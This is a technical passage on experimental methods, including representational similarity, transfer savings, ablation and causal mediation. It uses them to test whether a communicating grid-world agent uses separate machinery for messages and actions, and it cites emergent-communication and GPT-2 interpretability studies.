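In the example, suppose one message unit and one action unit each code the goal as +½ or −½, and a second action unit codes the position the same way. Then YᵀX has entries 1 and 0, ‖XᵀX‖ is 1 and ‖YᵀY‖ is √2, so CKA is 0.71. If the action pathway coded only the position, CKA would be 0 and the RSA score would be −0.5. The two scales can't be read in the same way, and *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) warns more generally that different measures often give conflicting views of the same systems.

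Rotation and overall scale don't affect CKA, just as they don't affect RSA, but stretching a single direction changes the CKA score. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property because a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map would give the same score to all representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are situations.

The test of CKA used ten image classifiers with the same design, trained from different random starting points. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be its counterpart. CKA found the counterpart 99.3 per cent of the time, linear regression 45.4 per cent, and various forms of canonical correlation 15.1 per cent or less. In transformers, the type of network behind language models, all the measures did reasonably well. This is good evidence that CKA can match layers trained for the same job. Message and action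 pathways have different jobs, so nobody knows in advance the right score for comparing them.

### Alike but separate

Messages and actions could score 1 on both measures without sharing any machinery. If the designer gives the agent two networks with no units in common, one for symbols and one for moves, and both receive the same observations, each might learn its own map of the goal and the agent's position. The distances within each map could be the same, yet ablating either network would leave the other intact.

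The maps need not even contain the same information to get a high RSA score. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one network to classify ordinary images and another to classify images with one added pixel, whose location revealed the category. They placed the pixels so that categories far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart in the image. The second network classified perfectly with the pixel and was near chance without it. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was close to the score for two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when they placed the pixels differently.

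They arranged this coincidence on purpose, but grid worlds can easily contain accidental ones. If a landmark always stands near the goal, the message pathway could encode the goal while the action pathway encodes the landmark, and the distances would still match. The experimenter should therefore move landmarks, goals and starting positions independently.

### Different but shared

A low score does not show that the machinery is separate, either. Suppose that, as in the four-situation example, one mechanism finds the goal and supplies it to both pathways, but the action pathway now encodes position twice as strongly. The distances in the action pathway become 4, 1, 5, 5, 1, 4. The RSA score falls from 0.5 to −0.28, and CKA falls from 0.71 to 0.24. If the weights applied to position are halved, the agent behaves exactly as before. Both pathways still get the goal from the same mechanism and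 carry it equally well.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains that CKA reacts so strongly because it squares the size of each component, so the directions with the most variation dominate, though they may have little to do with the task. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can push CKA down to about √(k/P) or lower, where k is the number of dimensions they share and P is the number of situations. With two shared dimensions and 200 situations, √(k/P) is 0.1.

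Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found that moving just one of tens of thousands of data points far enough could drastically lower CKA. They also shifted all the activity for one class of images in a direction that kept the classes apart. CKA between the original and shifted activity fell to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier still classified over 90 per cent of each set correctly.

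They then retrained an image classifier to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the original. Accuracy was 85.9 per cent before retraining, 85.5 when all the layers were made to score as similar, and 85.4 when they were made to score as different. They also made the chart of layer-by-layer scores resemble a Christmas tree. Ordinary training would not be expected to produce such extremes, but the experiment shows that CKA scores can change greatly with little effect on what a network does.

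Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much the hidden activity of a linear network with one hidden layer can vary without changing the output. The output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the weights before and after the hidden layer. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden activity but not the output. They used this kind of freedom to arrange a network's hidden activity in the shape of an elephant. In a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits, they rearranged the activity into two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training images.

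Training can remove much of this freedom. Braun and colleagues proved that among linear networks that solve a task equally well, those with the smallest weights all have the same similarities between situations. Robustness to noise in the weights also favours solutions whose similarities depend only on the training data, but robustness to noise in the input and good performance on new data do not. RSA is therefore better suited to agents whose training penalised large weights.

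*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to contradict part of this, because it concludes that similar representations are sufficient, though not necessary, for similar function. The disagreement is largely about what "function" means. *Bridging* tests whether a network's later layers can still perform the task when a small trained connector feeds them another network's activity. Matching representations make this possible because they contain the same information. Braun and colleagues look at each network's actual outputs, which also depend on the later weights. So if the representations in the agent's two pathways match, a new output layer could learn to read the symbol from either pathway, but the agent itself may read it from only one.

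### A referential game

In an early study, *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) applied RSA to communicating agents and got a very high score. They trained a sender and a receiver on a game in which both saw the same two photographs. The sender knew which one was the target and sent one of 100 symbols, and the receiver had to pick the target. Both agents received the photographs as the output of a trained image classifier, so the input already grouped similar objects together.

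The agents learned the game in 96 of 100 runs. In these runs, the RSA score between sender and receiver averaged 0.98, but the score between either agent and the input was 0.33. In the four failed runs, the score between sender and receiver was 0.39.

The agents had not agreed on what the photographs showed. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender's representations, while a cabin and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the sender's representations. The agents also picked the target 95 per cent of the time when Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the photographs with random noise. They had probably learned to compare low-level features of the two inputs. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) describes this as unsurprising, because a code based on low-level visual detail is an easy way to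 win such a game.

In a harder version, the agents saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object. Only 19 runs succeeded, with an average score of 0.90 between the agents. The 81 failed runs averaged 0.74, so agents could score fairly high and still fail to communicate.

The study compared one agent with another, and the sender only sent symbols, so the study can't show how a single agent divides its processing between messages and moves.

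### Setting a baseline

An untrained copy of the agent shows how much similarity comes from the architecture and the observations alone, which can be a great deal. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two random networks on 20 images and got a CKA of 0.99. A trained network and a copy trained further on similar images scored only 0.95. Kornblith and colleagues, however, found that trained networks were much less similar to untrained ones than to each other. The baseline evidently depends on the layer and the data, so the experimenter has to measure it for each agent.

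Random networks score highly because situations that look alike in the input also tend to look alike in the early layers. Cui and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the input's similarities from each network's similarities:

K′ = K − αK₀

Here K lists the similarities between situations in the network, K₀ lists them in the input, and α is the number that makes αK₀ fit K best. The correction lowered the score to 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair scored higher, as expected. Averaged over layers, the share of related networks that CKA could tell from random ones also rose from 24 to 50 per cent.

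This correction can remove too much when applied to the agent. If the observations show the goal and the position equally clearly, the input distances in the four-situation example are the same as the action distances, so subtracting them leaves nothing to compare in the action pathway. The experimenter should report the scores with and without the correction.

Unrelated activity can also have a high CKA by chance. Two unrelated sets of 100 independent, equally variable units will have a CKA of about 0.5 with 101 situations and 0.09 with 1,001. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) recommends shuffling the situations in one set many times and checking how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. If this happens in none of 199 shuffles, the p-value is 1/200.

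Gröger and colleagues attribute the chance score to the number of units relative to the number of situations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) refines this by replacing the number of units with the effective number of dimensions, which is small when a few directions account for most of the variation. If the 100 units varied mainly along five directions, the chance score with 101 situations would be about 0.05. The distinction mattered for the BLOOMZ family of language models, whose last-layer similarity to vision models increased with size after correction for chance. Reducing every model to 128 dimensions barely weakened this trend, so the larger models' extra width had not caused it.

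Searching for the best match among layers raises the score further. With four layers in each pathway there are 16 pairs, and the highest of 16 chance scores will usually be well above the average. Gröger and colleagues therefore also take the highest score in each shuffle. This test is still easy to pass, because any information that both pathways take from the observation is enough.

The experimenter also needs a noise ceiling, the highest score that the data would allow if the pathways matched perfectly. The agent's memory and its partner's behaviour vary between episodes, so even one pathway won't give the same distances twice. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) points out that researchers typically leave out the comparison of each condition with itself, which would show how reliable the activity is. The experimenter can split the agent's episodes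 in half and correlate the two sets of distances within each pathway. If these correlations are 0.81 and 0.64, the expected score for a comparison between half the message data and half the action data is at most √(0.81 × 0.64), or 0.72. A score of 0.5 would then be 69 per cent of the maximum.

### Separating purpose from output

Even a well-calibrated difference between messages and moves could come only from the type of output, rather than its purpose. Comparing informing by symbol with the coded lock changes the purpose but keeps the output the same, while comparing it with informing by movement changes the output but keeps the purpose the same.

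For each goal corner, the experimenter measures the distances between the agent's average activity in the different tasks. Suppose a change of purpose adds a distance P, a change of output adds a distance O, and the two changes move activity in unrelated directions. Informing by symbol should then be O away from informing by movement, P away from the lock, and P + O away from navigating alone. Measured distances of 2, 5 and 7 would give O = 2 and P = 5, so this layer would separate the tasks more by purpose than by output. If the difference in purpose reflects a partner model, interception should be close to the two informing tasks.

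A large P makes the layer worth investigating, but it may reflect only that a partner in view needs information, a fact the agent could observe without using. A small P doesn't rule out a communication-specific subsystem, because a direction along which activations vary little can still control the output.

### Comparisons inside one agent

No published study appears to have used RSA or CKA to compare the message and action pathways of a single agent. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016), which introduced CommNet, comes close. In a task with simulated cars at a junction, it plotted the agents' hidden states and the message vectors computed from them along their two main directions of variation. The hidden states were diverse, while the messages formed tight clusters, many of them near zero. The messages apparently left out much of the information in the hidden states,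 as the message pathway leaves out the position in the four-situation example. But a simple filter on a shared state would produce the same plots as a more elaborate subsystem for deciding what to say.

*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plotted representations from an early layer that processes observations in agents that learned phrases such as "Prey South". Situations with the same description formed clearer groups in these agents than in agents trained by a rival method. This suggests that learning to use language can reshape general perception, which favours shared machinery over a separate communication subsystem, but plots of one layer can't show how the agents used that layer. Similarity near the outputs would be even weaker evidence of shared machinery, because Lowe and colleagues' untrained message layer produced messages that correlated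 with the agent's actions.

*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared a model's quick answers with its slower, step-by-step reasoning by computing CKA at each layer, using only the words of the question and not the instructions that differed. An experimenter studying language-model agents could compare a note to a colleague with a private note in the same way. The instruction about who will read the note must come before the text used for the comparison. Most such models process text from left to right, so a later instruction could not affect the activity being compared, and the score would be a meaningless 1.

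### From similarity to a candidate

These measures count all activity, whether or not anything in the network responds to it. One of Braun and colleagues' transformations adds hidden units with arbitrary inputs and no outgoing weights. These units can change the similarity scores by any amount without changing the network's output. A score for a whole layer can also fail to distinguish functions that occupy separate subspaces, as in Saha and colleagues' networks. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) makes a similar objection to comparisons between language models and brains, arguing that they cannot address whether stages of processing are separable.

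Similarity can still help the experimenter decide where to look. If the pathways of the two-branched agent match closely in the shared layers and diverge two layers later, the experimenter can start the ablations where they diverge. In the original agent, good candidates for ablation are the directions that separate informing from both the lock and navigation. If ablating them leaves both informing tasks intact, they encoded the agent's situation but weren't needed for its messages. If informing fails, the experimenter can then measure how much of the goal's effect on the symbol passes through those directions.

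## Transfer between communicative and non-communicative tasks

If an agent uses the same machinery for two tasks, practice at one should usually make the other easier to learn. So an experimenter can also look for a communication-specific subsystem by watching the agent learn. They can measure how fast a pretrained agent learns a new task, freeze part of the agent while the rest learns, train the agent further on messaging and see how its other skills change, or damage it and see which skills recover at the same time.

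### Measuring savings

Savings are the share of training on a new task that earlier training makes unnecessary:

savings = 1 − (training needed after pretraining) / (training needed from scratch)

Suppose the experimenter trains the grid-world agent on a new signalling game, with new maps and a new partner, until it reaches a fixed success rate. These invented figures are the training times after different kinds of pretraining.

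| Earlier training | Episodes needed | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | – |
| Navigating alone | 60,000 | 0.40 |
| Opening the coded lock | 35,000 | 0.65 |
| Another signalling game | 30,000 | 0.70 |

Most of the 0.70 savings could come from skills other than communication. Training on navigation, which involves no symbols and no one to inform, yields savings of 0.40, presumably because it teaches the agent to see the grid and remember the lit corner. Training on the lock yields 0.65, so practice with symbols could account for another 0.25, leaving only 0.05 for a reusable communication skill.

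This may be an underestimate. The 5,000 episodes are a seventh of the 35,000 the agent still needs after learning the lock. Even a skilled agent also needs time to learn the new partner's code. If that alone takes 30,000 episodes, no pretraining could save more than 0.70. In a better game, the agent would have more to learn about when its partner needs to be told something.

A difference of 0.05 is also hard to measure. If the number of episodes varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10,000, the experimenter needs about 63 runs after each kind of pretraining to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

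The rival accounts differ most clearly in their predictions for pretraining tasks that use moves. If the agent has a communication-specific subsystem, pretraining on informing by movement should shorten training on the signalling game more than pretraining on navigation or interception does. If it has a partner model, interception should help about as much as informing by movement. If it has only a symbol-output subsystem, neither of these tasks should help more than navigation, and the lock should help about as much as another signalling game. If it uses shared machinery, a task should help to the extent that it overlaps with the signalling game in what the agent sees, remembers and does, whatever the task's purpose. The invented figures fit both the symbol-output and shared-machinery accounts, because the lock overlaps with the signalling game more than navigation does.

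### Other sources of savings

Comparing the signalling game with a control task removes the effect of shared perception only if both tasks require the same perception. If the game requires the agent to keep track of its partner and the control task doesn't, the effects of practice at tracking will be mistaken for effects of practice at communicating.

Differences in task difficulty also complicate the comparison. If the earlier signalling game takes 100,000 episodes to master and navigation takes 20,000, training to the same success rate gives the agent five times as much practice at signalling. But if the agent gets only 20,000 episodes of each, it may barely have learned to signal. The experimenter should make the comparison both ways and trust a difference that appears in both.

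Pretraining can also change how easily a network learns any task, for instance by moving its weights into a range where the learning rule works better. To measure this effect, the experimenter can pretrain another copy on the same observations and outputs but reward it at random. If this copy still learns the new task faster than an untrained network, the speedup can't come from having learned a useful skill.

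### From signalling games to human language

Most published transfer experiments test whether signalling games help networks learn human language. This is a different question from whether communicating and acting use the same mechanisms, but the experiments show how much the choice of control matters.

The earliest of these tests, *Emergent Communication Pretraining for Few-Shot Machine Translation* (Li, Ponti and colleagues, 2020), examined whether communicating about images prepares a network for translation. A speaker network received a photograph and sent a string of symbols, and a listener network had to pick out the photograph from a large set. After training two such pairs, the researchers built a translator from the listener of one pair and the speaker of the other, then trained it on a small number of translated sentences.

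With 500 English–German sentence pairs, pretraining on the game raised the translator's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, from 4.28 to 6.48. When the translator had an adapter, a small extra layer between the two networks, pretraining raised the score from 5.21 to 7.52. Without pretraining, the translator with the adapter scored only 7.25 with 1,000 sentence pairs, so pretraining at least halved the number of pairs needed to reach that score.

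However, Li and colleagues compared pretraining only with random starting weights, not with pretraining on a non-communicative task. A task like the coded lock might have helped just as much. They also left open what the networks had learned. Pretraining didn't help more with image captions than with parliamentary proceedings, as it should have if the networks had learned about images.

In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) added better controls. They trained a new language model on the speaker's messages instead of reusing the speaker's weights, and then trained it on a small amount of human text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, for Romanian and Hebrew.

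| Pretraining | Romanian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | 446 |
| Messages from an untrained speaker | 313 | 575 |
| Messages with the symbols shuffled | 211 | 383 |
| Original messages | 198 | 375 |

Pretraining on messages from an untrained speaker made the model worse than no pretraining, so the benefit depended on the speaker having learned the game. But shuffling the symbols within each message preserved 81 per cent of the benefit for Romanian and 89 per cent for Hebrew, so most of the benefit came from which symbols the speaker used together rather than from their order.

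*XferBench* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) turned this method into a benchmark for how closely artificial languages resemble human ones. A model trains on 15 million symbols from an artificial language and then on 2 million tokens from each of ten human languages. The score is the model's average prediction error (cross-entropy) on new text, so lower is better.

As a control much like the coded lock, the benchmark pretrains some models on strings of nested brackets, which have structure but no sender or receiver. The score (lower is better) was 5.43 without pretraining, 5.34 and 5.36 after two kinds of bracket strings, and between 5.30 and 5.38 after messages from six signalling games. The best game improved the score by only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the better kind of bracket string. Training on random symbols worsened the score to 5.50, which shows that pretraining can also make a network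 harder to train.

In a follow-up, *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) adjusted the settings of a signalling game to get the best possible benchmark score. Their best languages scored better than Hindi, the weakest of the human languages. Across games with randomly chosen settings, success at the game explained about 16 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores (a correlation of −0.40). The entropy of the symbols, which is higher when messages use many symbols about equally often, was a better predictor of transfer, explaining about 32 per cent (−0.57).

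*A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) recommends more comparisons with conventional synthetic data to find out which properties of emergent languages help. Even with perfect controls, the benchmark would not show how the speaker is organised internally, because it transfers only the speaker's messages. Yao and colleagues also transferred the speaker's weights, which gave a perplexity of 655 on Romanian, worse than the 553 for the same type of network trained on the speaker's messages. A speaker whose messages are useful for another task may therefore have weights that are less useful for it.

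### When only the code is different

Transfer between two tasks can be poor even when they use much of the same machinery. Suppose symbol A meant north-west in the old signalling game and means south-east in the new one. The agent may use the same units to work out what its partner needs to know, but it first has to unlearn the old meanings. If learning the new game therefore takes 110,000 episodes in total, the savings are −0.10, even though the games share most of their machinery.

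Before the new game begins, the experimenter can reduce this problem by resetting the weights that connect the hidden units to the four symbols and the weights that take the partner's symbols as input. Every pretrained agent should get the same reset, including those that practised on the lock. Any remaining savings must come from deeper in the network.

In a translation experiment, Li and colleagues froze the pretrained speaker and listener and trained only the adapter between them. The BLEU score was 0. The symbols in the pretraining games had no connection to English or German words, and this mismatch could explain the failure.

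Boldt and Mortensen also froze the main body of a pretrained network, but let it learn new representations for words. They measured English–French translation with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters and also runs from 0 to 100. The network scored 24.7 after pretraining on messages from the best signalling game and 4.3 without pretraining. The two studies differ in other ways, but this is the pattern we would expect if the frozen part of the network was useful and only the word representations had to change.

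Which pretraining task scores best can also depend on which weights are trained afterwards. In the same translation test, with the main body of the network frozen, all six signalling games gave higher scores (16.2 to 24.7) than the two kinds of bracket strings (10.5 and 12.0). When the whole network was trained, on less text and at a lower learning rate, the bracket strings gave 35.0 and 34.3, while the best game gave 30.7. Experimenters who each tried only one of these settings could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether communication helps.

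### Freezing the candidate subsystem

Savings alone don't show which part of the agent carried over what it had learned. To test a candidate subsystem directly, the experimenter can freeze it and make it available to a new agent. In the grid world, the trained agent's hidden units all feed into one another, so freezing the 20 candidate units and resetting the rest would change the input to the frozen units. It is simpler to run a frozen copy of the whole agent alongside a new one and give the new agent the activity of the copy's candidate units as extra input.

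The new agent then learns one of four tasks: informing by movement, the lock, navigation or interception. If the candidates are communication-specific, they should speed up informing by movement but not the other three. Symbol-output units should speed up the lock, and a partner model should speed up informing by movement and interception. If the machinery is shared, the candidates should help on all four tasks, probably no more than other units from the same copy.

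The experimenter should repeat the test with 20 other units matched for activity, and with 20 units from an untrained copy, because a newly trained readout can succeed even on a random network. The new agent might also build its own communication subsystem during the test and ignore the candidates. To check this, the experimenter can cut off the input from the candidates after the agent has learned the task. If performance doesn't drop, the agent no longer needed the candidates, though they may have helped it learn.

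*In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (Martinez, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pretrained messages help agents adapt to new tasks. One network, the Information Agent, observed a grid world and sent messages made of 32 numbers. Another, the Control Agent, received the same observations and the messages, and chose the actions. The two trained together on seven types of task. The researchers then froze the Information Agent and paired it with a new Control Agent on tasks not used in that training.

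The table shows how many millions of training steps this new agent and an ordinary agent each needed to reach 90 per cent of the best performance by any method. The savings are calculated from the published averages, which cover only the runs that reached the target.

| Task | With frozen messenger | Ordinary agent | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.57 |
| Cross a room with obstacles | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.32 |
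| Avoid moving obstacles, small room | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.00 |
| Avoid moving obstacles, large room | 7.0 | 7.9 | 0.11 |

These figures don't include the 50 million steps of pretraining. Martinez and colleagues don't describe any pretraining for the ordinary agent in this test, so the savings could come from general knowledge of grid worlds.

A more useful comparison from the same work removes one of the Information Agent's training signals, a score for changing the Control Agent's choices in helpful ways. Without this score, the Information Agent learns only to predict what will happen next, including its own next message. The score was its only training signal from the Control Agent's success, so this version comes close to a non-communicative pretraining control. New Control Agents paired with it took almost twice as long to match the performance of those paired with the full version.

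This is better evidence that training a network to influence another agent adds something beyond training it to predict the world. But the network may have learned from the score only which features of the world matter for choosing actions, which would also help an agent working alone. The designers also made the messenger a separate network from the start, so the experiment can't show whether a single agent would develop such a part on its own.

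### Interference from further training

The experimenter can also train the finished agent further on messaging and see whether its other skills change. Suppose a new partner uses the four symbols in a different order. The agent learns the new code and then attempts the other four tasks with learning switched off.

If the further training changes a communication-specific subsystem, performance should change on informing by movement but not on the lock, navigation or interception. Changes to a symbol-output subsystem should affect the lock, and changes to a partner model should affect informing by movement and interception. If the tasks share machinery, performance could change on all four. Performance could improve or worsen in each case, so the experimenter should measure the size of each change as well as its direction.

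Changing the code is a poor test for a communication-specific subsystem, because the agent can adapt by altering only the connections to its symbols. Performance on the lock would then drop most, whatever happens deeper in the network. A better test would keep the code and change the social problem, for example by pairing the agent with a partner that forgets where the goal is and needs reminding. As a control, another copy of the agent should learn an equally demanding change to the lock, such as having to enter the symbol again after a delay.

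Training can change shared units along directions that other tasks don't use, so a lack of interference doesn't prove that the tasks use separate machinery. Interference can also occur between tasks that share no machinery in any interesting sense, because changing many weights at once can disrupt unrelated skills. Random weight changes of the same overall size would show how much disruption to expect from their size alone.

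There is little published evidence on transfer between communicative and non-communicative tasks. In *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a large multilingual model further on a communication game, and it translated better than an unsupervised baseline in all four languages they studied. The experiment shows that practice at communicating can change another language skill, but it was designed to improve translation and did not measure any effect on acting.

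*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2026) tests whether training teams on several tasks at once with a single message system raises their win rates. The tasks included collecting objects in a grid world, fighting battles in the video game StarCraft II and playing simulated football. The communicating teams usually won more often than teams trained on many tasks without messages and than teams trained on one task at a time.

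Zhu and colleagues compared agents with and without communication, and with and without multi-task training, but used a different algorithm for each of the four combinations. The win rates therefore can't separate the effects or show whether communication benefits especially from practice on other tasks. The study also didn't train agents on one task and then transfer them to another, freeze any component, or include a non-communicative pretraining control. Its method directly rewards messages that predict the sender's actions, so a close link between messages and actions in these agents could result from the training objective.

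### Relearning after ablation

In the last design, the experimenter damages the agent, retrains it on one task and checks whether other tasks recover without practice. The damage has to impair all five tasks, since an unimpaired task can't recover. Suppose the experimenter permanently disables enough hidden units to impair all five, then retrains the agent only on informing by symbol. These success rates, in per cent, are invented.

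| Task | Intact | After damage | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform the partner by symbol | 90 | 50 | 88 |
| Inform the partner by movement | 80 | 45 | 72 |
| Open a coded lock | 90 | 50 | 57 |
| Navigate alone | 95 | 60 | 63 |
| Intercept the partner | 85 | 48 | 52 |

The agent regains 27 of the 35 points (77 per cent) it lost on informing by movement without practice. It regains 18 per cent of its loss on the lock task and about 10 per cent each on navigation and interception. This pattern favours a communication-specific subsystem. Recovery on the lock task instead would have favoured symbol output, and recovery on both interception and informing by movement would have suggested a partner model. If the tasks shared machinery, all of them should recover to some extent.

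But the agent may have built a new subsystem during retraining that serves both informing tasks. The experimenter can check this by giving an untrained agent the same amount of practice at informing by symbol and then testing it on informing by movement. If it does nearly as well as the damaged agent, the recovery is weak evidence about how the original agent worked. Frequent tests during retraining also help, because a sudden early recovery in both tasks is more likely to come from surviving connections than from a new subsystem.

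The experimenter also learns little about the disabled units from this version of the experiment, since they play no part in the recovery. To test a particular candidate subsystem, the experimenter can scramble the weights leading into its units instead of disabling them, and allow only those weights to change during retraining. If retraining the units on informing by symbol also restores informing by movement, both tasks depend on what those units compute. Repeating the procedure on a matched set of other units would show whether any other part of the network could have produced the same result.

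## Causal mediation and circuit comparison

An ablation shows whether the agent can do without a component. When a change in the situation changes what the agent does, causal mediation analysis measures how much of that influence passes through the component. Statisticians developed the method for problems such as drug trials. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin for them. If the aspirin also affects the disease, the drug works partly directly and partly through the aspirin, which is called a mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to language models, with a neuron or an attention head as the mediator.

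### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let x be the original situation and x′ the changed one. M(x) and M(x′) are the component's activity in each, and Y is the output of interest, such as the probability of sending a certain symbol. Y(x, M(x′)) is the output when the network receives x but the experimenter overwrites the component with its activity from x′. Then

total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)

indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x)

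direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x)

For the indirect effect, only the component's activity reflects the change. For the direct effect, everything except the component reflects it.

Statisticians need assumptions to estimate these quantities in medicine because a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. A network can process the same situation any number of times, so the experimenter can save the component's activity in one run and copy it into another. Researchers call this activation patching, and it is the same operation as resampled ablation.

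Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to trace gender bias in GPT-2. In one example, the model gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she" after "The nurse said that", and 13.1 times the probability after "The man said that". To measure one neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set the neuron's activity to its value in the sentence about the man. They did the same with attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them.

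### Moving the goal

Suppose the experimenter suspects that 20 of the grid-world agent's hidden units serve communication. They run one episode with the goal in the north-west corner and another with the goal in the south-east, for which the symbol is D. They then rerun the first episode, replacing only the 20 units' activity with their activity from the second.

| Task and output | Goal north-west | Goal south-east | North-west, candidate patched | Total effect | Indirect effect |
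|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform by symbol: sends D | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Navigate alone: steps towards the south-east | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Open the coded lock: enters D | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The third row shows that the candidate units are not specific to communication. When the agent enters the same symbol at a lock, with nobody to inform, 74 per cent of the goal's effect passes through these units, almost the same as the 75 per cent for the message. Only 7 per cent of the goal's effect on movement passes through them, so they seem to carry the corner to the symbol outputs whatever the symbol is for. Cases where the agent informs by movement provide a further check, because symbol-output units should carry little of the goal's effect there.

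The two runs should differ only in the goal. If the experimenter lets the agent act freely, it will take a different path after the first step and see different things, and the candidate subsystem's activity will reflect those differences as well as the change in goal. It is safer to replay the same recorded observations in both runs and compare the outputs at one chosen moment.

### Why a route isn't a function

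The 0.60 describes only how information about the corner reaches the message, and the agent needs more than that to inform its partner. Suppose another set of units encodes that the partner hasn't seen the goal. Their activity is the same whether the goal is in the north-west or the south-east, so patching replaces each value with an identical one and their indirect effect is zero. Yet ablating them might stop the agent from sending messages.

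Finding these units requires a different contrast, in which the goal stays in the same place and the partner either has or hasn't already seen it. The output is now the probability of sending the correct symbol, which should be high only when the partner hasn't seen the goal. In the lock task, the matching contrast is whether the door is already open. If the second set mediates 0.55 out of a total effect of 0.70 on the message, but only 0.03 out of 0.72 in the lock task, it isn't just a mechanism for outputting symbols.

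The second set of units could still be a partner model. If these units also carry much of the effect that the partner's knowledge has on the agent's steps in the interception task, they track that knowledge for any purpose. If they carry little of it, they are a good candidate for a communication-specific subsystem.

### Redundant routes

Mediation can also miss a component when another one does the same job. Suppose the agent has two sets of units, either of which can trigger a message when the partner hasn't seen the goal. The experimenter takes an episode in which the agent sends a message and overwrites the first set with its activity from an episode in which the partner has already seen the goal. The agent still sends the message, because the second set triggers it. The same happens if the experimenter overwrites only the second set, and the agent stops sending the message only when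 both are overwritten.

This test starts from the changed situation and takes the component's contribution away:

removal effect = Y(x′) − Y(x′, M(x))

The indirect effect, which starts from the original situation and adds the component's contribution, gives the opposite result. Copying either set's activity into an episode where the partner already knows is enough to trigger a message. The results also reverse if both sets must be active for the agent to send a message. In this table, 1 means the patch changes whether the agent sends a message, and 0 means it doesn't.

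| Patch | Either set is enough | Both sets are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Add one set's contribution | 1 | 0 |
| Remove one set's contribution | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both sets' contributions | 1 | 1 |

The difference between adding and removing is an interaction, meaning that the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing:

removal effect = indirect effect + interaction

total effect = indirect effect + direct effect + interaction

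When either set is enough on its own, the indirect and direct effects are both 1 and the interaction is −1, so the total effect is 1 and the removal effect is 0. In the table for the moving goal, the indirect and removal effects would be equal if removing the candidate's contribution lowered the probability of sending D from 0.85 to 0.25. The direct effect would then be 0.20 and the interaction 0.

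Vig and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for the effect of adding a component's contribution, but *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the effect of removing that contribution. The 2026 paper calls the effect of adding it the "pure indirect effect", and describes removal as the default in current research.

### How much interaction there is in real networks

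Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the indirect effect and the removal effect of every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of Mary-and-John sentences. The head that contributed most when added, a "name mover" that copies the right name to the output, had an indirect effect of 2.575. Its removal effect was only 0.294, because the interaction was −2.281, and it ranked twelfth by that measure. Four backup heads that behave like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by indirect effect, but between 15th and 128th by removal effect.

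Ranking by indirect effect fails in a different way. Nine heads help the model notice that a name occurs twice in the sentence. All nine ranked in the top 26 by removal, but their indirect effects were close to zero, and only one ranked in the top 26 by that measure. The comparison sentences contained no repeated name, so the nine heads' contributions had no repetition to act on when the experimenters added them there.

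How closely the two rankings agree depends on the comparison sentence. For subject–verb agreement, where the two sentences differ in a single word, the rank correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996. For the Mary-and-John task, it was 0.919 when the comparison sentence swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a bound that explains this pattern:

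|interaction| ≤ ‖change in the component‖ × ‖change in everything that bypasses it‖ × curvature

The curvature is how far the later layers' response departs from a straight line over the relevant range. A smaller change in the situation therefore leaves less room for interaction, but a very small change can hide components. With swapped names, four of the heads that detect repetition would have dropped out of the top 26 in the ranking by removal too. The experimenter should therefore try more than one contrast on the grid-world agent, and treat a large interaction as a sign that the component's role depends on the rest of the network.

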